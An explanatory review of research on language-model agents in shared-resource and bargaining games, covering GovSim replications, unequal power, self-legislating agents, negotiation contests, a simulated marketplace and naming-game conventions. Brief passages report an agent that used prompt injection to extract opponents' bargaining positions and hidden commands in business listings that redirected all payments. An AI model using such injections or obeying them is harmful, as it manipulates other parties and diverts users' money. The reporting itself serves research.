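Rules and monitoring can give light fishing a higher payoff than heavy fishing. If a heavy fisher pays a fine *f* with probability *q* per round, light fishing spreads once *qf* exceeds the heavy fisher's payoff advantage. With an advantage of 4 tons and a one-in-five chance of a fine, the fine must be above 20 tons. Repeated contact can also keep fishing light if users retaliate against overuse, though retaliating by fishing harder depletes the lake for everyone. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom documented communities that sustained real fisheries, forests and irrigation systems with their own rules and monitoring.

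The players in this model copy whoever earns more, and the stock falls as a side effect. They make no forecasts, whereas language model agents can try to predict what will happen to the stock, though their predictions can be wrong.

### One month in the GovSim fishery

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, introduced GovSim, the simulation from which most later work starts. Five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose their catches, learn what everyone took, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the limit of 100. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses for good. With stock *S* and total catch *H*, next month's stock is

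$$S' = \min\big(100,\ 2(S-H)\big)$$

After a catch of *H*, a stock of *S* recovers fully if 2(*S* − *H*) is at least *S*, so the largest safe catch is half the stock. For a full lake, that is 50 tons, or 10 tons per agent.

If one agent takes 20 tons a month while the other four take 10, the first month's catch of 60 leaves 40 tons, which double to 80. The second month's catch leaves 20, which double to 40. In the third month the agents want 60 tons and only 40 exist. By then the greedy agent has caught 40 tons and the others 20 each, so agents that imitate the most successful would copy the greedy one. But even if the greedy agent caught all the remaining fish, it would end with 80 tons. It would have caught 120 if everyone had shown restraint for twelve months.

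Greed can still make sense for an agent that expects others to take whatever it leaves. Once the group is catching the safe maximum, an extra ton caught now means two fewer next month. If all five agents share that loss equally, the agent that took the ton gains 1 ton and loses 0.4. This is the public goods game again, with a multiplier of 2 and a group of five. The incentive to take extra weakens if the others will wait too, because a ton left in a depleted lake for three months can become eight, and each agent's share of that is 1.6 tons.

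Agents can therefore overfish because their incentives favor it even when they foresee the decline, or because they don't foresee it. Telling them the safe catch should help much more in the second case.

### The first results

Piatti and colleagues ran groups of five identical language models in the fishery and in two scenarios with the same arithmetic, a pasture and a polluted river. The resource lasted all twelve months in 53.3% of runs with GPT-4o, the highest survival rate. The rate was 46.7% with Claude 3 Opus, 40% with GPT-4 Turbo, 20% with Qwen-110B, 6.7% with GPT-4 and 0% with the other eight models in the main comparison. All of these models are now far behind the best ones, so the survival rates are mainly of historical interest.

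The researchers blamed poor forecasting for most of the failures. Language models that did better on separate questions about the resource also sustained it for longer, but this is weak evidence because more capable language models tend to be better at many things.

Piatti and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt saying that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. They meant it to evoke universalization, the moral habit of asking what would happen if everyone acted alike. Average survival rose by four months, although the payoffs had not changed. But the sentence also gave the agents the safe limit, so they no longer had to calculate it and could all settle on the same number.

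When the researchers also removed conversation for the four language models that had survived most often, overuse rose by about 22%. More than half of what the agents said was negotiation, mostly over catch limits, and nearly all the rest was sharing information. Only about 1% was excuses or punishment, so threats probably contributed little to the benefit of talking.

Another experiment resembled the arrival of a defector in an evolutionary model. Four GPT-4o agents had three months to establish a norm before a fifth joined, with instructions to maximise its own profit and no knowledge of what had happened before. The survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, a difference of three runs with 15 runs per condition. The newcomer's ignorance may have contributed to the fall as well as its selfishness. In at least one run, the others persuaded the newcomer to catch less.

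### What changed in the replications

Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishery experiment with three runs per language model. GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and the newer DeepSeek-V3 survived all twelve months every time. GPT-4o mini always emptied the lake in the first month, before the agents had a chance to talk. With the universalization sentence, it survived every run and caught exactly the safe amount. Such a complete change suggests that it had overfished because it didn't understand the danger, rather than out of self-interest.

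Later studies contradicted the claim that only the largest language models can manage the lake. Van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, found that language models trained for step-by-step reasoning outperformed general ones of similar size, and that newer models depended less on explicit limits. Silverio and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility Study*, achieved sustainable fishing with a reasoning model of only 14 billion parameters. They also tested other moral prompts, with and without numbers, and concluded that the universalization prompt helped mainly because it included a number.

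Curvo and colleagues also reversed the task. Agents shared a house and had to remove rubbish before it made the house unliveable, though removing it lowered their own payoffs. Five language models kept the house liveable for twelve months in every run, although the same models had lost the fishery within two months in every run. The researchers describe the two games as mathematically equivalent. If they are, payoffs can't explain the difference. They suggest that the agents were more averse to losses, and that the models' training text contains many examples of people taking turns with chores.

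### Overuse without conversation

GovSim is an easy test, because the safe catch is a round number and an agent that takes it still earns plenty. These results therefore may not mean that better language models solve the problem. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested a setting where restraint required agents to give up more. Four copies of GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite or Grok 4.3 each managed one household's electricity and drew on a shared reserve that regrew like a fish stock. The agents could not talk to each other. Their prompt included an instruction to keep their own household supplied for as long as the run lasted, and a warning that heavy use could reduce the reserve's future capacity.

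The households together needed 11 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a round from the reserve. When the reserve could regrow by at least that much, all three language models kept it close to or above the level at which it regrew fastest. When it could regrow by at most 9.17 kWh, they had nearly emptied it by the end of round 24 in 29 of 30 runs. They could have avoided this by cutting some of their less urgent demand.

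The researchers then calculated what selfish households would do in the same setting. Selfish play preserved the reserve if each household valued the next round at 95% of the current one, but at 90% it depleted the reserve about as badly as Grok did. Selfishness alone therefore doesn't explain the outcome; the agents would also have to be impatient. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues leave the cause open, because poor planning, a partial understanding of regrowth and a failure to coordinate could all look like impatience. Having the models reason for longer cut Gemini's average shortfall from 46% to 10% of the target level but did not help GPT or Grok. This suggests that poor planning was a large part of the problem, at least for Gemini.

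### Unequal power over the stock

Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, argues for incentives over forecasting. Four copies of a language model shared a pool of $120 for up to twelve rounds, again without conversation. After each round, the remaining money doubled, up to $120. In the equal version, each agent could take up to $30 a round. In the others, one agent moved last and saw what the rest had taken. This agent was either a "boss", with the same limit as everyone else, or a "king", who could take everything left. In the last version, the king also told the others how large the pool was and could lie about it. The table shows the percentage of five runs in which the pool lasted all twelve rounds.

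| Language model | Equal power | Boss | King | King who reports the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Across all eleven language models Borah tested, survival fell by 34.5% with a boss, 72.7% with a king and 87.3% with a king who reported the pool. Replacing "king" and "peasant" with neutral labels made no real difference in the two models tested. The agents answered questions about regrowth almost perfectly, and they recognised 92% to 96% of the time that sustainable use yields more over several rounds. Borah concludes that the behaviour of powerful agents, not faulty reasoning, caused the collapses.

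However, the payoffs don't support a simple incentive explanation. In each round, an agent earned a third of what it took plus a quarter of what everyone left. Suppose three peasants take $15 each, leaving $75. A king who takes $15 earns $20, and the pool recovers. A king who takes all $75 earns $25 and ends the game. Taking everything therefore gains the king $5 once and costs it about $20 in every round that would have followed. GPT-4o mini's kings took 96% of what was left on average, and their pools lasted a single round. They out-earned their peasants, and imitation would reward only that, but they gave up most of the income they could have earned. The quiz answers don't rule out bad planning during play, just as correct answers didn't predict play in the collective-risk game.

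The effect of incentives is easier to see in runs where the pool did not collapse. The group earned the most, $1,440, if nobody took anything. But taking $3 gained an agent $1 and cost it only $0.75 of its share in the remainder, so each agent did slightly better by taking more, as long as the pool could recover. With equal power, groups of GPT-5 and Llama agents preserved the pool in every run but earned only about $920, more than a third less than they could have. This is just the kind of loss to expect from self-interested agents. Llama's total is exactly what four agents earn by taking $15 each for eleven rounds and the maximum of $30 in the last.

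### Elected leaders

*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) added elections to GovSim. Groups of eight or twenty agents fished for up to six rounds, and the stock grew each round by a random factor between 1 and 3. Before each harvest, four candidates with attitudes ranging from altruistic to competitive each proposed a plan, and the other agents voted. The winner led the discussion but had no power to limit anyone's catch.

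Groups with elections caught 55.4% more in total and lasted 128.6% longer than groups with no leader, but elections were no better than a good permanent leader. With GPT-4o and a prompt to be honest, 63% of groups of eight with elected leaders lasted all six rounds, compared with 90% of those with a permanent leader who cared about the group's total. Groups with a permanent competitive leader lasted barely more than one round, and elections mainly protected groups from such leaders.

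The leaders changed no payoffs, but that doesn't show they corrected the agents' bad forecasts. Candidates fished too, and some were prompted to value the group's catch above their own, an instruction no agent in the leaderless groups received. Timing may also have mattered, because leaders announced a plan before the first harvest, while leaderless groups could talk only after it. All the leaderless groups of twenty GPT-4.1 agents emptied the lake at the first harvest, before they could talk. A fairer comparison would let the leaderless groups talk before they start fishing.

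### Laws that agents write themselves

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), Rehm gave five agents power over one another. The agents fished, talked, and could each propose a law written as a short computer program. If a majority approved the law, the software enforced it from then on. Laws could cap catches, impose fines, move savings or expel a member. Every agent needed 7 units of fish a round and starved if its catch and savings fell short.

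When the lake could supply 50 units a round and the agents needed 35 in total, the share of runs that lasted twelve rounds without starvation rose from 52.5% to 75.0% if agents could legislate. The gain is promising but uncertain, because it was no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrected for making six comparisons. Catch limits, the most common proposal, change the payoffs directly, as the evolutionary model requires, but agents can also learn from them how much is safe to catch. The gain could therefore come from either effect or both.

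When the lake shrank to a supply of only 28 units, self-government made practically no difference. With it, 2.5% of runs succeeded, and without it, none did. Restraint alone could no longer feed five agents, so the group had to draw on savings, lose a member or starve. Rehm still counted a run as a success if the group expelled someone, as long as nobody starved. Agents often proposed expulsions, but across all the lakes they passed only 1.6% of the proposals whose preview named the agent to be expelled.

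Self-interest explains part of this. Qwen 3.5 122B approved its own expulsion laws 85% of the time when they turned out to remove another agent and 3% of the time when they removed the model itself. Presentation also mattered, because when Rehm put the same law to the vote repeatedly, it passed 8% of the time if the preview named the victim and 55% if the removal would happen later. Starting with 100 units in a common treasury raised the success rate to 27.5%, usually with all five members still in the group. Better forecasting could not have replaced those units. Letting agents reason for longer raised success by the same amount, but through earlier or more frequent expulsions.

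### Learning from those who catch more

Gupta and colleagues come closest to comparing the evolutionary harvest model with language models directly. They first simulated ten rule-based agents who fished, punished overuse and copied higher earners. Then they had seven language models make the decisions, with ten runs per condition and at most 50 rounds. The prompts gave the agents altruistic or selfish initial beliefs but did not explain how catches affected the stock. This deliberately made forecasting difficult, because the agents had to infer the effect from experience.

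Among the rule-based agents, altruistic groups lasted longest when fish regrew slowly, and mixed groups did best when fish regrew quickly. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o matched the first pattern. No language model reliably matched the second, and smaller models usually collapsed early when fish regrew slowly, whatever their initial beliefs. The partial match is little evidence about selection, because almost any theory would predict that light fishing preserves a slow-growing stock. The language model agents also read how their peers had done and decided for themselves what to change, rather than copying strategies.

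The researchers then removed parts of the design for three of the language models. Groups lasted 16.2 rounds on average when agents could neither see their peers' results nor vote on a shared norm. Seeing results alone raised this only to 17.6, while voting alone raised it to 27.1. Groups that started selfish lasted 38.2 rounds with voting alone, longer than when they could also see who was earning more. This difference is the best evidence in these experiments that comparing incomes does harm. Gupta and colleagues suggest that selfish agents imitated short-term winners, which is the mechanism in the evolutionary model. However, survival time is an ambiguous measure because a run also ended when the first agent starved, and some altruistic groups fished so little that they starved while the lake was still healthy.

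### What conversation adds

Promises that cost nothing should not matter in a one-shot social dilemma, but the lake can have more than one equilibrium. If the other four agents each take 25 tons, the fifth can't save it. But suppose all five agree to take 10 tons and treat any breach as the end of the agreement. A cheat can take at most the 60 tons that the others leave, and only once. If there is another month with probability δ, keeping the promise is at least as good when

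$$\frac{10}{1-\delta} \ge 60, \qquad \text{that is, if} \quad \delta \ge \tfrac{5}{6}$$

An agent that expects the others to keep such a promise then prefers to keep its own. Talk can create that expectation without changing any payoff, whereas the contracts that Tewolde and colleagues tested do change payoffs. GovSim publishes every catch, which helps because agents can check whether the others kept their promises.

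Conversation also lets one agent work out a safe catch for the others. Curvo and colleagues put one GPT-4o mini agent among four DeepSeek-V3 agents. In one run, the GPT-4o mini agent caught 20 tons in the first month. A DeepSeek agent pointed out the risk and proposed 10 tons each, and the GPT-4o mini agent agreed on condition that the others did the same. All three groups with this mix survived. With two GPT-4o mini agents, one group in three survived, and with three, the fish stock collapsed in the first month, before any agent had spoken. Talk did not always save a group with only one over-fisher, since groups of four GPT-4 Turbo agents and one GPT-4o mini agent lasted less than four months on average.

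An evolutionary model without communication would miss the effects of both the promises agents make in discussion and their calculation of the safe catch. Removing the discussion phase can't separate these effects, because it removes both. A better experiment would state the safe catch in every prompt and compare groups that can talk with groups that can't. If talk still helped, promises or persuasion would be the likely reason.

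Even if talk stops an agent from over-fishing, it may not change which agents become common. An agent that takes 20 tons in the first month while the others take 10, then apologises and takes 10 like them, finishes 10 tons ahead of the agents that corrected it. Within a single group, anyone copying the highest earner would copy the over-fisher, and a population with more over-fishers is more likely to exhaust the lake's fish before the first conversation.

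## Bargaining and shared conventions

The agents at the lake could have divided a safe catch of 50 tons in many ways other than 10 tons each. Any division would have preserved the fish as long as everyone expected it and kept to it. A customary share is therefore a convention, a pattern that people follow because they expect others to, although a different pattern could have worked too. Names are also conventions, and evolutionary game theory treats both alike. A population drifts into one of several possible conventions and seldom leaves it, but some are easier to leave than others.

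### Dividing ten units

In the demand game, two players have 10 units to divide, and each names a demand without knowing the other's. If the demands add up to 10 or less, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise both get nothing. The table shows a player's payoff when the possible demands are 4, 5 and 6.

| Own demand | Other demands 4 | Other demands 5 | Other demands 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
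| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

When the two demands add up to exactly 10, neither player gains by changing its demand, so the payoffs alone don't determine how the players will split the units. Under replicator dynamics, a population in which everyone demands 5 is stable, because a newcomer who demands 4 gets only 4 and one who demands 6 gets nothing. A population in which two thirds demand 4 and one third demand 6 is also stable, even though it wastes a fifth of the units. Both kinds of player average 4 units, while a newcomer who demands 5 averages only 3.3.

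### Which splits last

In *An evolutionary model of bargaining* (1993), the economist H. Peyton Young worked out which splits would last if players sometimes made mistakes. Members of two populations, such as buyers and sellers, meet in pairs to play the demand game. Each player looks at a sample of the other side's recent demands and makes the demand that would do best against it. Occasionally a player demands something at random instead. Unlike in payoff-based imitation, players don't copy higher earners.

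Suppose that custom gives buyers 7 units and sellers 3, and that a few sellers demand 4 by mistake. If a share *p* of the demands in a buyer's sample are for 4, the buyer can expect 7(1 − *p*) units by insisting on 7, or a certain 6 by giving way. It gives way if *p* is above 1/7, or 14%. When the custom is 5 each, a player gives way only if *p* is above 1/5. In general, a player who customarily receives *x* units gives up one of them if

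$$p > \frac{1}{x}$$

Unequal splits are easier to upset than equal ones, because the side with the larger share loses less by conceding a unit than it could lose by holding out. If mistakes are rare and the two sides have the same tastes and sample size, the population spends nearly all its time at the equal split.

In Young's model, the number of mistakes needed to make a player change its demand is proportional to the number of past demands it looks at, so the side with larger samples is harder to move. If buyers look at 20 past demands and sellers at 10, the most durable split gives buyers about two thirds. For language model agents, the sample corresponds roughly to the bargaining history in the prompt, which a developer can lengthen or shorten. The model therefore makes a testable prediction that agents with longer histories will end up with larger customary shares.

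The most durable split also depends on the kind of mistakes players make. Naidu, Hwang and Bowles (2009) found that it can be different if players deviate only in directions that could benefit them, for example by demanding too much but never too little. An agent trained to be agreeable might instead tend to demand too little. To apply the theory, researchers would have to measure which mistakes a language model makes.

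### Fair offers

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a division and the other accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about its own payoff should accept any positive offer, so a proposer who expects this should offer as little as possible. People usually offer more. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) uses a human baseline with an average offer of 40% and a rejection rate of 16%.

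Nowak, Page and Sigmund (2000) showed in *Fairness versus reason in the ultimatum game* that fair offers can evolve if proposers can learn which deals a responder has accepted before. In a simple example, proposers divide 10 units. Uninformed proposers always offer 1, while informed proposers offer the least that the responder is known to accept. If a share *q* of proposers are informed, a responder who holds out for 4 earns 4*q* per game on average, and one who accepts anything earns 1. Holding out earns more if *q* is above one quarter.

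This argument assumes that responders' thresholds adapt to what they earn, at least over generations. Bin Tareaf tested whether language models adjust their thresholds immediately when the payoffs change. Responders from a set of twelve open-weight language models received fixed offers of between 10 and 50 points out of 100. In one version of the game, responders received 40 points for rejecting an offer, so they should have rejected anything lower. Only the one model with special training in reasoning set its threshold at 40. Two others moved their thresholds part of the way, two moved them in the wrong direction, and three never showed a threshold. These models were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, so larger ones may do better.

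Fair offers from language models would not by themselves support the reputation theory. Models already often defaulted to the equal share in the collective-risk game, even when contributing nothing would have given them a higher payoff.

### A competition between negotiators

Real negotiations also involve tone, persuasion and the chance of failing to agree. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) invited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write prompts for negotiating agents. Every agent ran on GPT-4o mini, so differences between them came from the prompts. Each agent negotiated with every other over a lease, a job offer and the price of a chair, in about 120,000 negotiations altogether. In the lease and job negotiations, both sides could gain by trading concessions on different issues.

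Agents reached a deal in about 68% of the price negotiations and 69% of the others. The failures matter because, as in the demand game, an agent can lose more by failing to agree than by accepting a slightly worse split. Another language model rated each prompt for warmth and dominance on a scale from 0 to 100. According to the fitted equations for the lease and job negotiations, raising warmth from 0 to 100 increases the chance of a deal from about 57% to 73%. The same increase raises an agent's average result over all negotiations by about 260 points but lowers its result per completed deal by about 60 points, out of roughly 1,800. Warm agents therefore did better because they reached deals more often. Dominance had almost no effect on the chance of a deal but added about 40 points to an agent's result when there was one.

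Warmth and dominance together explain less than 1% of the variation in points between individual negotiations. Participants also chose their own prompts, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of tone, and warm prompts may have been better in other ways. For example, one prompt with a warmth score of zero was "Be the worst negotiator possible".

The agent that claimed the most value for itself used prompt injection, slipping commands into its messages that made opponents' language models reveal their bargaining positions. It ranked in the bottom 4% for the impression it left on opponents. If users copied whichever prompt earned most, this one might spread at first, but its advantage would shrink as more opponents guarded against prompt injection, as the overall winner already did. The winner prepared at length before bargaining, reached deals in 81% of its negotiations and ranked near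 the top for both its own gains and its opponents' satisfaction. But the organisers counted satisfaction towards the ranking, whereas selection by earnings would reward satisfying opponents only if it led to more or better deals.

Vaccaro and colleagues also ran 1,550 negotiations between the agents and 259 people. People's ratings of the experience correlated moderately (0.54) with those of agents, which suggests that some of what made an agent pleasant for other agents to deal with also made it pleasant for people.

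### Speed and order in a marketplace

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market built at Microsoft with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, all fictional and each represented by an agent. Each customer's agent searched for a restaurant or contractor, exchanged messages with businesses, received proposals and paid for one. The customer benefited only if the purchase included everything requested, and benefited more when the price was lower.

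When a perfect search tool gave each customer's agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total benefit for customers. Customers did worse with an ordinary keyword search, and worse still as the list of results grew. Increasing the list from three results to 100 lowered their total benefit by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 at its minimal reasoning setting and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they found.

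Agents also strongly preferred the first proposal to arrive, choosing it over two others 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the language model and market. Even in the market where it was least biased, GPT-4.1 chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13%. At those rates, a business that always replied first and made $1 profit per sale would earn about as much as one that always replied third and made $4.50. If customers' agents keep this preference, selection among businesses will favour fast replies, an effect that an evolutionary model based only on price and quality would not predict.

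The size of the harm is less clear. The related test of search order used three identical businesses, and if the test of proposals did too, taking the first offer did the customer no harm. The losses from longer lists are better evidence of harm, since accepting an early proposal from a poorly suited business would cause them. But the agents may also have lost value by choosing worse businesses to contact.

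Stronger language models resisted manipulation better but were still biased towards early proposals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ignored nearly all the fake awards, false reviews and hidden commands that the researchers put into business descriptions. With GPT-4o and two smaller models, hidden commands often redirected all payments to the dishonest business. The smaller Qwen3-14B often stopped before paying. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not apply to current agents.

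### The missing test of bargaining theory

These bargaining experiments do not test Young's prediction or the reputation theory of fair offers. In the competition, each pair of agents had no record of how others had settled, so no custom could develop. The marketplace was also static, and neither customers nor businesses learned from earlier sales. No one appears to have directly tested an evolutionary bargaining prediction with language model agents.

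Researchers could test this by starting two populations of agents at a 7–3 split, showing each agent a sample of recent demands, and letting them play the demand game for a long time. If the theory is right, the split should move towards 5–5 when both sides see equally long histories, and in favour of the side with the longer history when they don't. For the ultimatum game, researchers could reveal or hide what each responder had accepted before. They would also have to let users or agents replace strategies based on earnings.

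### The naming game

Researchers have tested the theory of conventions more directly with names. In the classic naming game, two randomly chosen agents meet, and the speaker picks a name from its memory. If the listener knows the name, both forget all others. If not, the listener adds it to its memory. The population ends up with a single name, even though no agent sees the whole population or tries to make it agree.

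Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, gave a version of this game to copies of Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In each interaction, two agents each chose a letter at the same time. Both gained 100 points if they matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent saw its last five interactions. Its prompt described a single partner and did not mention a population. The standard set-up had 24 agents and ten letters, which were shuffled for each agent in every interaction.

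Each population converged on one letter. All but the Llama 2 populations did so within 15 population rounds, or about 30 interactions per agent. Agents rarely agreed at first, but agreement rose rapidly as one letter became more common than the others. The classic naming game predicted this pattern well. Populations of up to 200 Llama 3 agents also converged, as did populations choosing from all 26 letters.

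The larger populations needed about as many population rounds as the smaller ones. According to *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026), the total number of interactions in the classic game grows as *N*^(3/2), so each agent in a population of 200 should need nearly three times as many interactions as each agent in a population of 24. The results may differ from the classic game because the fixed list of letters prevents larger populations from accumulating more competing names.

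In this experiment, the set of agents is fixed and names compete for adoption among them. The results therefore support an evolutionary account of how conventions spread, but not predictions about which agents become common.

### Which name wins

In the classic game, all names have the same chance of winning, but this was not true with language models. The researchers ran further games with only two letters, Q and M. Before any interaction, agents from all four models chose each letter about half the time. Yet both newer Llama models settled on M in all 40 runs, and Llama 2 did so in 36. Claude's populations settled on M 26 times and Q 14 times. If neither letter had an advantage, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time.

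The bias came from how agents reacted to mixed experience. When a Llama 3.1 agent had played M against a partner who played Q, and then Q against a partner who played M, it chose M in the next interaction 85% of the time. When the letters in this history were swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time. A test of isolated agents with empty memories could not have detected this difference.

The researchers then started with populations in which every agent used the same letter, and added committed agents that always played the other one. They looked for the smallest committed group that could make all the other agents switch.

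| Language model | Population | Agents needed to replace M | Agents needed to replace Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |

Experiments with people found a tipping point between 21% and 25% of the group, and theoretical estimates range from 10% to 40%. The simple theory correctly predicted that a tipping point exists, but no single percentage fits all four language models. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned Q without any committed agents, so agreement on Q was not stable for them. For most of the models, the thresholds depend on a time limit of 30 population rounds, and a smaller committed group might succeed with more time.

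### Training data and replications

Language models' training data includes text about coordination games, so their agreement might only reproduce that text. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, showed the simulation's prompt to 14 language models. Most identified a coordination game and advised repeating a successful choice, and many predicted that the players would converge. Barrie and Törnberg also object that the simulation's code makes agents keep the most recent name that matched, which already favours agreement.

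In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answer that this rule is a standard part of the naming game. They also found that language models interpret the prompt as describing two players. Sticking to the first successful name makes sense with one partner, but it would prevent a population from agreeing if different pairs started with different names. They are less confident about the ultimatum game, because most language models they informally tested in early 2024 said their choices were based on published research.

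Training data could easily explain why agents repeat what worked, but knowledge of earlier experiments less easily explains why Llama 3.1 prefers M only after a mixed history, or how one committed agent can convert 47 others. The origin of the rule "repeat what worked" matters for forecasting mainly if the deployed task looks different from the textbook game, because an agent might then not apply the rule.

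Bin Tareaf's replication found that convention formation was the only robust result among the five kinds of game in the benchmark. When all agents saw the list of names in the same order, they seemed to agree without negotiating, because they shared a preference among the names. When each agent got its own random order, agreement took one and a half to two and a half times as long in seven of eight language models and became unreliable in the eighth. Flint Ashery and colleagues had shuffled the names from the start, so a common list order can't explain their result. But the comparison shows that a shared reaction to the prompt can easily be mistaken for a negotiated convention.

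### Following the majority in larger groups

Agents that can see everyone's choice face a different task. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, showed one agent at a time the current opinions of all the others and asked it to choose between two equivalent options. If *m* is the share favouring the first option minus the share favouring the second, most language models chose the first with a probability close to

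$$P(m) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2\kappa m}}$$

This is the same S-shaped curve as in payoff-based imitation, but with the size of the majority in place of the payoff gap. The coefficient κ measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. If everyone else already agrees, an agent dissents with a probability of about $e^{-2\kappa}$. A group of *N* agents can therefore expect less than one dissenter at a time only if

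$$\kappa > \tfrac{1}{2}\ln N$$

For most of the language models, κ also fell as the group grew. De Marzo and colleagues estimate that full agreement becomes impractical beyond about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000.

These limits apply to unanimity, which is a strict standard for a large group. If each agent dissents 1% of the time, a group of 1,000 will almost never be unanimous, but it still has a convention for most purposes. De Marzo and colleagues compare the limits to the 200 or so personal relationships that people can maintain, but people in such groups don't read a list of everyone's opinions before each decision. Agents in the naming game see only their own recent encounters, so longer lists of opinions cannot weaken their agreement.

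### When every player is a copy

In a large population, players' mistakes largely cancel out unless they lean in the same direction, as they may when the players are copies of one language model. Suppose every agent chooses the letter M with probability 0.51 and Q otherwise. In a population of 24, M leads by only half an agent on average, while chance typically moves the lead by about five, so either letter may get ahead. In a population of 10,000, M leads by 200 on average and chance typically moves the lead by about 100, so M is ahead about 98% of the time. If half the agents leaned slightly towards M and the other half leaned equally towards Q, the two letters would be equally likely to lead in either population.

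In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) simulated naming games with two words. They recorded how likely four language models were to choose each word after every possible history, then used these probabilities to simulate populations of many sizes. As populations grew, one word won more often, until it won every time. The population size at which this happened ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the language model and the words. Either convention could therefore emerge in a small pilot, even when a large deployment would almost always produce the same one.

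Populations did not always settle on the word that individual agents preferred. Llama agents with empty memories tended to prefer "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Given a choice between "her" and "his", Qwen and Phi populations settled on "her" and GPT-4o and Llama populations on "his", although the agents had started with nearly identical preferences. A classic naming game with a fixed individual bias did not predict such results well. Even for Phi, which it fitted best, its predictions were far off for five of eleven word pairs.

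Equations that used the recorded probabilities did much better for large populations. Forecasting is therefore easier when the agents are copies of one another, because measuring one agent's reactions reveals those of all the others. Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, reaches a similar conclusion for other simulated societies. If all agents respond to the same population-wide signal, a model of one average agent becomes more accurate as the population grows, but the error can persist at any population size when agents respond to different neighbours or groups.

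Shared mistakes are more damaging to predictions about which conventions last. Suppose one bargaining custom collapses after three simultaneous mistakes and another after five. If each player errs independently 1% of the time, three particular players err together once in a million rounds and five once in ten billion, so the second custom is far more durable. If all the players are copies that err together 1% of the time, either custom can collapse once in a hundred rounds, and Young's method of counting mistakes would no longer distinguish them. Real agents fall between these extremes, because language models that share the same leanings still usually choose their words partly at random.

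A population that mixes language models may settle on the preference of its strongest model instead of averaging the preferences of all of them. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) studied mixed naming games across seven families of language models and found that the stronger model's convention took over. Larger models more consistently repeated the most common name in their memories, which gave them more influence over the rest.

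## Strategies written by language models under simulated selection

In the naming games, a fixed set of agents chose among competing names. Finding out which agents would become common takes many more games, because selection keeps changing the mix of players. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) made this practical in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* by asking language models for whole strategies instead of single moves.

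### From a description to a program

The researchers give a language model the rules of a game and ask it to describe a strategy with a certain attitude, such as aggressive or cooperative. A second request turns the description into a short computer program that reads the history of play and returns a move. The researchers repair or replace programs that don't run. The working programs play each other many times, and an evolutionary simulation uses their payoffs to determine which attitudes spread.

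This saves a great deal of computation. In the larger study that Willis and colleagues published in 2026, each simulation run involved about 82 million moves and there were 100 runs in each of six conditions, but the language models wrote only 9,216 strategies for all the runs.

Developers can also read and test a program before it acts. The most typical public-spirited program from GPT-5.4 Mini contributes to the public good in the first round, and afterwards only if at least half the group contributed in the previous round. Testing every program on every possible history of a small game also showed that one prompt did not work as intended. In the common-pool game, asking for a "collective" strategy led all three language models to write programs that were closer to the selfish ones than to those for "altruistic", "benevolent" and "prosocial".

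A program can't talk, reread the rules or revise its strategy. It can react to other players only in ways that the language model coded in advance. Writing a strategy may also lead a model to calculate more than it does in live play. Huynh and colleagues found that, in the collective-risk game, several language models compared two plans correctly when asked to, but their moves did not reflect the comparison.

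### Twelve agents in a two-player game

The 2025 study used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a repeated prisoner's dilemma with 1,000 rounds per match. Two cooperators earn 3 points each per round and two defectors 1 each, while a lone defector earns 5 and its partner nothing. For each language model and style of prompt, the researchers collected 75 strategies: 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral. One style asked for a strategy directly, another had the language model criticise and revise its first attempt, and a third disguised the game as a real situation. (Claude often refused to write an aggressive strategy for a story about scientists sharing findings, so the researchers made it about commercial engineers.)

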